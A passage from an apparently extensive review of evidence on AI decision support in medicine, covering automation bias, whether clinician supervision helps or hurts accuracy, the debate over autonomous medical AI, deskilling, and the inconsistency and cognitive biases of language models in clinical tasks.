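Doctors' use of Shaked also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 7% eight hours later. Yesil attributes the drop during shifts to fatigue, but doctors may also have been busier later in their shifts. Either way, a tool that doctors have to open may go unused when they most need it. AI Consult avoids this problem by running automatically, though clinicians can still ignore it.

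Tools that predict a specific event have more promising results. In emergency departments, triage nurses decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that estimates each patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, then recommends an urgency level and explains it. The nurse makes the final decision. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study in which nurses with an AI triage tool identified critically ill patients more accurately and patients moved through the department faster. As in breast screening, the predictions can be checked against what later happens to patients.

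*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes an early-warning system on hospital wards that detects when a patient is getting worse and automatically calls the rapid response team, the staff who treat patients in sudden danger. It reports that calls to the team rose and deaths in hospital fell. *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (Europa Press, 2026) says deaths fell by 18%, apparently in the same US study.

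The finding is plausible because the alert brings help to the patient without waiting for a busy doctor to act on it. But it is an association, and the alerts may not have caused the whole fall in deaths, since other changes in care or in the mix of patients could also have contributed. A randomised trial would be the best way to rule these out.

Other studies are still checking whether the AI's advice is right. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluated an LLM tool in 550 cases at four newborn units in rural Kenya. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct.

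### Did the tools make clinicians more consistent?

None of these studies measured noise directly. Each clinician saw different patients, so we can't tell whether two clinicians would have treated the same patient the same way.

The nearest evidence is from the 2025 Penda study, which tracked how often individual clinicians left red alerts unresolved. Clinicians who did better than 90% of their colleagues left alerts unresolved in about 20% of visits at first and 0% by the end. Most others improved too, but those near the bottom got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest in the tool. The tool may therefore have reduced errors overall but widened the gap between the best and worst clinicians, which would mean more level noise. That conclusion is tentative, because the measure relies on GPT-4o's ratings and some clinicians may have had harder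 cases.

Agweyu and colleagues report how much the tool's effect varied between clinics, but not whether clinicians with the tool differed less from one another than those without it. Their data could help to answer this, because the panel rated an average of about 19 visits per clinician. The researchers could compare the spread of clinicians' average ratings in each group, after adjusting for differences between their patients. A narrower spread with AI would suggest less level noise. To measure pattern noise and occasion noise, they would have to run a noise audit with and without the tool.

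## What happens when clinicians follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial fully followed the tool's red alerts in only about a fifth of the cases that doctors reviewed, so good advice often changed little. Experiments have found many examples of clinicians rejecting right advice and also of clinicians accepting wrong advice. When an AI tool is more accurate than the clinician who supervises it, the clinician's corrections tend to make the results worse, and some experts conclude that AI should eventually do parts of the work alone. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, most of which comes from written or simulated cases.

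### How supervision can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI tool gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician reviews every answer and has the last word.

| | AI is right (900 cases) | AI is wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts the answer | 720 right | 80 wrong |
| Clinician overrules it | 180 wrong | 20 right |

The final answer is right in 740 cases, compared with 900 for the AI alone, because the clinician corrects 20 wrong answers but changes 180 right answers to wrong ones. Supervision raises accuracy only when the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce.

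This clinician overrules one in five right answers and one in five wrong ones, so whether they overrule the AI is unrelated to whether it is wrong. A more discerning clinician might change only 18 right answers to wrong ones and correct 60 wrong ones, for a total of 942 correct answers. To do that, clinicians need some way to identify which answers are wrong. Telling them to trust the AI less won't achieve this, because they would overrule more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

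Overriding AI without lowering accuracy gets harder as the AI improves. If a tool is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who corrects all ten errors still lowers accuracy if they also change more than ten right answers to wrong ones. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to add an error than to find one. People who use a formula have the same problem when they see too many "broken legs", or cases they think are exceptions to it.

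This count weights all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally harmful. Supervision could be worthwhile if correcting the AI's 20 wrong answers saved lives and changing 180 of its right answers to wrong ones led only to unnecessary scans. For supervision to do more good than harm, the average benefit of a correction would have to be more than nine times the average harm of a wrong change.

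Whether 740 correct cases is a gain or a loss depends on the comparison. If the clinician would have got 700 of the 1,000 cases right without AI, the tool improved the clinician's accuracy, even though the AI alone would have got more than 740 right.

### Doctors who accept planted errors

Automation bias can lead clinicians to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, with the option of consulting GPT-4o's recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers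 had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The doctors who received some flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the doctors with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the three cases where it was flawed. The effect may have been larger among doctors who read the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

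The trial measures the harm of wrong AI advice compared with right advice. Both groups had AI, so it does not show that flawed AI is worse than none. A tool that is wrong in half of cases is also unrealistic. The planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points in each affected case, so a tool that made such errors in one case in ten would lower the average score by about two points. The benefit of its good advice could easily outweigh that.

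Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors too. The misleading referral diagnoses and the bad handover described earlier support their point. To show that doctors defer to machines in particular, researchers would have to tell some participants that the same wrong advice came from a colleague. But even if doctors trust AI no more than they trust each other, its errors can do more damage, because a hospital's AI tool can make the same mistake with every doctor who uses it, while colleagues make different mistakes.

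Doctors may need help with each case, since training in AI did not protect them from wrong advice. A second trial from Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

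The traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three other LLMs, so it effectively gave the doctors more opinions. The traffic light may work less well on errors that AI makes naturally. The other LLMs were unlikely to share an error that researchers had planted, but in Zöller and colleagues' study of pooled diagnoses, LLMs tended to agree with one another when they were wrong.

Clinicians also can't rely on noticing when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank their diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their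 minds, but apparently not whether it had made their diagnoses more accurate.

### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI tool that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then estimated the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

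The AI made the experts more accurate on average, reducing their typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's estimate crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

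An estimate can get closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true figure is 24%. An expert who estimates 15% alone and 27% with AI has cut the error from 9 points to 3, but now wrongly concludes that the sample is good enough to test.

Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 changes from right to wrong as automation bias, a rate of about 7% of the 560 assessments. They note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% could overstate the AI's influence, because pathologists often change their own answers and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many would have switched to a wrong answer anyway. It could also understate the risk, because the 560 assessments include images where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and automation bias in this sense could not occur in those.

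The researchers also measured anchoring by calculating how far each expert moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55.

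Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but moving halfway is not necessarily a mistake. Averaging two independent estimates of equal quality would produce the same shift, and is a recommended way to reduce noise. The experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, although less strongly, which is better evidence of bias.

Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned right answers 19 times with the ten-second countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

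### Do explanations help?

If an AI tool gives its reasons, a doctor might be able to see where it went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 101 US radiologists, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table's last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. A range means the figure differed depending on whether the AI's explanation was sound.

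| Format of the advice | Gain over no AI | AI's own accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 65% for its first choice | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

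Spitzer and colleagues' figures do not really support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the steps agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They gained mainly by accepting more of the correct diagnoses. When a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, 94% still agreed with it, which suggests that few were checking the steps closely.

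GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists shown this format received better advice. The format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The figures for wrong advice are especially uncertain because GPT-4 made only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format.

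Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses accepted most of the AI's wrong first choices. This is surprising because a differential diagnosis is supposed to prevent premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. If so, doctors would do better to write their own list before reading the AI's.

In an earlier experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a deliberately biased AI model. The explanations highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray that the model treated as important, but gave no argument that a doctor could check. Written reasoning does give doctors an argument to check, although it may not describe how the LLM reached its answer. Based on the two experiments, hospitals have little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard.

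### Why doctors reject right advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than people. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

However, Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice and about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's. Whether people trust an algorithm more or less than a person may depend on whether they have seen the algorithm fail, as staff had at the veterans' hospital that dropped its diagnostic formula.

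Doctors can also miss out on right advice because they never receive it. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors who could use it, but the researchers carefully prepared the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Some doctors may never have received the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers, so algorithm aversion may not explain the whole gap.

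A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

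The first worked example shows why this could happen even if clinicians had no particular dislike of AI. Anyone who sometimes overrules a more accurate adviser, without knowing when the adviser is wrong, will introduce more errors than they correct. The finding therefore counts against letting the less accurate party overrule the other at will. It does not show that doctors have nothing to add, since their answers did add something when Zöller and colleagues used software to pool them with an LLM's.

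### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues used this evidence to challenge the usual view that AI should assist doctors. They argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. They think autonomous AI, which acts without a clinician approving each decision, will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

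Medical Economics and epocrates describe the main studies behind the essay.

| Task | AI | Doctors | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about symptoms | Rated favourably in 97% of cases | 50% | 159 simulated consultations with Google's AMIE |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | Simulated consultations with AMIE |
| Putting the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex cases given to OpenAI's o3 |
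| Diagnosing on a limited test budget | Right about four times as often, at 19% lower cost | | 56 difficult cases given to a Microsoft system |
| Finding the right insulin dose | 15 days (median) | More than 56 days | Randomised trial with diabetes patients |

Some of these comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. Those competing with the Microsoft system could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial is more convincing because it involved real patients, and because regular blood sugar readings show whether a dose is working. But choosing an insulin dose is a narrower task than diagnosing a new patient, who could have any of a wide range of conditions.

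The essay is selective about evidence from older models. It sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, yet it cites GPT-4's score of 92% in Goh's trial from late 2023. This has some logic, since a win by an old model suggests that a new one would win too, while a loss may be out of date. But choosing studies this way will make AI look better if some of the old wins were due to chance or an easy test.

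Two of the four authors also stand to gain if autonomous AI succeeds. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to want evidence from researchers without a stake in the result, though they do not make the argument wrong.

### Do the results carry over to real patients?

The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given well-prepared facts. He doubts that it can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which symptoms matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when ordinary people described a case to it than when it read the written case. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that sets out both sides.

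Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants in that study were describing somebody else's illness. For example, when the scenario gave the patient the worst headache of their life, the participant reported a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would not have softened it. The criticism is fair, but people also speak for patients in ordinary medicine. Parents describe their children's symptoms, and the son of the woman with tuberculosis gave her history.

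Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite research by Zeltzer on 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor then saw the patient. The doctors had access to the AI's advice, but their recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is the best evidence so far that AI can do well without a doctor preparing the case. But the doctors may not have read the advice, and better recommendations don't necessarily make patients healthier.

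Prasad, a critic of the essay, says that in every study where AI beat doctors, a human expert had first assembled and checked the case. "Every" is too strong, because the visits Zeltzer studied are an exception. Prasad adds that AMIE scored only 56% with a hundred real patients. We can learn little from that figure without knowing how doctors did with the same patients.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji raises the more important objection that better performance on measurable steps does not always help patients, as hospitals have learned over decades. He cites the Kenyan trial as an example. The same caution applies to claims that doctors make care safer by supervising AI, because none of the studies in this dispute compared the health of patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by a doctor and AI together.

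Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics. He told Southwick that the lack of regulation and of rules on liability and payment is holding this research back. Hospitals can't easily run trials of autonomous care when nobody has settled who would pay for it or who would be liable if a patient died.

### The case for keeping a clinician in charge

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on Goh's trial, accept that AI may become better than doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a doctor's lasting role is to take responsibility for decisions. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they point out that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines come from studies of other people, who may be healthier than the patient or want different things. A doctor may be right to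 depart from the standard answer, but "someone must answer for that deviation".

This is a good argument for having a person discuss the options with the patient, but a weaker one for letting that person overrule the AI's diagnosis, because a patient's wishes don't affect whether there is a clot in their lung. A hospital could let the AI estimate the chance of a clot and leave the doctor and patient to decide whether a risky treatment is worthwhile.

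Parsons and Rodman also say that doctors weigh options differently when they know they will be held accountable for the result. That is probably true, but accountability could make decisions worse as well as better. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need. Rodman has done unrelated work for Google, and Parsons reports no financial interest.

The American Medical Association (AMA) also insists on keeping doctors involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but they might change their minds if they knew the LLM was more accurate than a doctor. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

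Wachter compares doctors to hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only afterwards that he did more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare medicine to driving, and say that cars with human drivers and automatic safety features still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. This comparison would be more persuasive if researchers could count harm from autonomous medical AI as they count road deaths.

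A supervising doctor may also have responsibility but little real control. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor who learned to trust an AI tool after it was right 20 times in a row, if the tool is then wrong about the next patient. A tool that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of giving 20 right answers in a row, so such a streak is weak evidence that it is safe to stop checking.

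The US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper in August 2026 that raised the possibility of assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as doctors. This approach could suit tools that work alone better than requiring a doctor to approve every answer, provided that somebody keeps checking the tools' results after regulatory approval.

### What happens to skills that doctors stop using

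Doctors can supervise AI only if they can still notice when it is wrong, and using it may erode that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of doctors who used AI to help them find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they did worse than before they had started using it, according to athenahealth's *When AI does the thinking, who stays sharp?*. One of the researchers called this "the Google Maps effect", because people who always follow a satnav get worse at finding their own way.

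Other changes over the same period, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. The comparison also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention. A doctor who is used to having growths highlighted may scan the screen less carefully, which might take only a few sessions to correct, while a real loss of skill would take longer to reverse.

Emanuel and his co-authors see loss of skill as one more reason why AI alone will outperform doctors. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, writing with flight safety experts from Lufthansa, see it as a reason to change how doctors use AI. According to Ophthalmology Times, they warn that medicine should treat AI as a "digital copilot" and not as an autopilot, because many pilots lost skills after airlines adopted autopilots. They argue by analogy and do not measure doctors'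 skills.

Aviation also offers a remedy. ACSH's *AI’s Potential to Help, Hinder, or Hollow Out Human Expertise* quotes official advice that pilots should regularly fly by hand when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole flight. A hospital could likewise have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI.

When doctors practise without AI on real patients, however, they may miss more disease. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, doctors found adenomas in about 14 more patients out of every 100 with AI than without it. If the difference were the same at a hospital that switched off its AI for one patient in ten, doctors would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients out of every 1,000. When doctors use AI to interpret X-rays or written cases, they could avoid this problem by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. They would then get practice on every case, and the patient would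 still benefit from the AI.

Hospitals would need some of this practice even if AI took over most diagnosis. Emanuel accepts that they must have skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline.

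## Are AI tools themselves biased and inconsistent?

A hospital needs to know whether an AI tool would give the same patient the same answer tomorrow, even if a doctor supervises it. An LLM's answer can change when someone repeats or rewords the case, and misleading details can lead it to a wrong answer, much as they do a doctor. In one comparison, LLMs varied far less than doctors but gave even lower priority to a kind of advice that doctors already neglect. When many hospitals use the same model, they all share such mistakes.

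### Why the same question can get different answers

A fixed formula has no occasion noise. Two clinicians who enter the same measurements for the same patient get the same APACHE score, as *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* points out.

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early draw can change the rest of the answer. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* explains that the same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. If a model recommends restarting an anticoagulant in 70% of runs and withholding it in 30%, two doctors who ask about the same patient will get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

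A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Lowering it makes answers more alike but not necessarily more correct. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models as agents that look up records and place medical orders themselves. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-4B's orders differed between runs in 10 of the 20 tasks where it ordered anything. At 0.05, the orders differed in 3 of 20, but the model's success rate stayed at about 30%.

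The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, was less stable. At the higher temperature, its orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any, and in 26 of them it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Commercial tools use much larger models, so these rates don't apply to them. But the experiment exposes a weakness in how researchers test agents. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, which hid the differences between them.

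Three other causes matter in practice.

- **Wording.** Two doctors rarely describe a patient in the same words, so differences between doctors can reappear in the AI's advice.
- **Order.** A finding may count for more if it comes first.
- **Updates.** A company can change a model, or the hidden instructions that go with it, without users noticing.

### Asking again

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six AI tools about four hospital decisions that had no single right answer, putting each decision to each tool five times. The tools included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the medical tool OpenEvidence. They split three to three on whether to restart an anticoagulant after bleeding in the gut. Across the four decisions, two tools picked at random would have agreed only 48% of the time.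 The British consultants were similarly divided over whether to admit an 88-year-old to intensive care.

Some tools also changed their recommendation for the same case in two of the five runs. OpenEvidence was the most consistent. The study used only four cases, all chosen because they were debatable, so we can't infer from it how often tools change their recommendations in ordinary use.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used a wider range of questions and newer models. They asked each model 150 patient questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's for 89.3% and Grok 4.1's for 84.7%. ChatGPT changed its advice on about 9 questions and Grok on about 23. The researchers used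 the public websites, so they could not tell whether sampling or an unannounced update caused the changes. Physicians also judged the two answers without seeing them side by side, so noise in their ratings may account for some of the apparent inconsistency.

Other tests found almost no variation. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), Gemini and ChatGPT each gave a consistent diagnosis for each of 52 invented cases, across every repeat and every equivalent version. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers to 15 questions about bird flu stayed very close in meaning. But this measure can miss important differences, because two long answers can be similar overall and still differ on whether to restart a drug.

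Average scores can hide even more inconsistency. *AI in respiratory care* found that the accuracy of six models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, held steady over seven days, but a model can score the same every day while getting different questions wrong. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score typically varied by 0.4 points or less over five runs, yet its final answer was identical in all five for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the test and on how the model got its information. Many of those questions asked for a list, so some of the changes may have been trivial.

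A written procedure can make an LLM more consistent, as it can a clinician. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran 50 triage cases ten times each. An LLM system that carried out a written guideline step by step got 47 cases right on every run. When the LLM only read the guideline and gave an overall judgment, it was almost as consistent but got 43 right on every run. A version that searched the web changed its answer between runs in 13 cases.

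### Less scatter than doctors, and a deeper blind spot

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with doctors in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*. In a 2017 survey, 137 US primary care doctors rated how likely they would be to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services with two imaginary patients. Avnat and colleagues gave the same survey to seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, asking each to play 137 doctors of different ages and backgrounds.

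The models' ratings were 40% to 50% as spread out as the doctors' on the five-point scale. This comparison is fair for a hospital where every doctor consults the same model, but it understates the variation among hospitals that choose different models.

The doctors had a known tendency to neglect advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits, although such advice can add years to a patient's life. On the services where doctors were divided, 38% of them gave this advice high priority, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. The models reduced the noise but made this bias worse. Several models still chose services that would add more years of life, on average, than the doctors' choices, so the models were not worse overall.

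### Changing the words but not the illness

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether irrelevant wording affects LLMs more than physicians. They rewrote cases to change or omit the patient's sex, or to make the patient sound more emotional or more uncertain. Ten physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient's language was more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

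A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers also looked separately at the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.8 points higher |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.3 points lower |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5 points lower |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.0 points lower |
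| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 14.2 points lower |

The physicians' figure is not very informative, because the researchers had selected cases where physicians were stable. The models' losses are still informative, but the researchers tested only older or fairly small models. The most stable of the five, MedGemma, was also among the least accurate to begin with.

The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. This is a statistical bias, and it could increase the workload at a hospital that used such a model for triage.

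An irrelevant sentence can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) added one containing a medical term to neurosurgery exam questions, and accuracy fell by up to 20.4%. Users may get no warning when this happens. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that many models remained about as confident as before when rewording a question without changing its meaning changed their answers.

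### Anchors, frames and other people's opinions

Early tests found that LLMs show some human biases more strongly than people do. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave GPT-4 ten cases, each in two versions with the same facts. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that 75% of its answers favoured lung cancer surgery when the case gave the survival rate, but only 12% did when it gave the death rate. The gap among physicians in earlier research was 34 percentage points. GPT-4 always listed a pulmonary embolism when a case began with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the same case began with the patient's chronic lung disease. But it showed almost no base-rate neglect, which is common in doctors.

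Newer models reason at length before they answer, which only partly reduces bias. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested such models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on ten biases. One model reduced six of them, but did so by giving inflexible answers. Hindsight bias persisted in all the models. So did the effect of adding an inferior third option, which also swayed the Italian doctors in Belle's experiments. The models' recommendations differed from those of 2,507 physicians in every scenario. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reached a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B.

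Anchoring also appears when information arrives in stages, according to *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026). In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed on a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a skin cancer, in a 70-year-old man whose lymphoma had returned. Evaluators labelled this anchoring, but hindsight can bias such labels as much as it can when doctors label each other's mistakes.

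Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether anchoring affects ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public. They added a remark to some cases that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the tool's advice shifted 13.3% of the time with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Of the 32 shifted answers, 30 stayed within the range that physicians considered acceptable. The remark made no significant difference in clear cases.

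The tool made more serious errors without any anchor. It rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of emergencies as not urgent enough. Both kinds of error pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so they would partly cancel out in an average. The figure for emergencies comes from only four vignettes, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool never underrated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

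A wrong opinion sways models more when it is attributed to a clinician than to a layperson. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then added a wrong diagnosis, attributed either to neighbours with no medical training or to experienced clinicians, and asked the model to reconsider. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from medical exams.

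| Model | No opinion added | Neighbours' wrong opinion | Clinicians' wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3% | 52.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.2% | 60.3% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 37.7% | 17.5% |
| Med42-70B | 56.4% | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Med42-8B | 48.8% | 42.2% | 7.7% |

The last four models, which developers had adapted for medicine, were the easiest to mislead. Medical training may have made them defer to doctors, but the experiment can't confirm that.

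The two versions of the advice also differed in wording. When Fang and colleagues changed only the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to neighbours. That gap is about half as large as the one in the main experiment across all the cases, so wording probably explains the rest. It's sensible to give a clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, since clinicians are usually right, but the models gave it too much weight given that they already had all the evidence. No physicians took the same test, so we don't know whether they would have resisted the advice better.

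### Changing only who the patient is

Ramaswamy and colleagues also varied the patient's race, sex and barriers to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. None had a significant effect. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. A 14-point gap would be a serious injustice, so the result doesn't prove equal treatment. The barriers to care are also only a rough stand-in for income.

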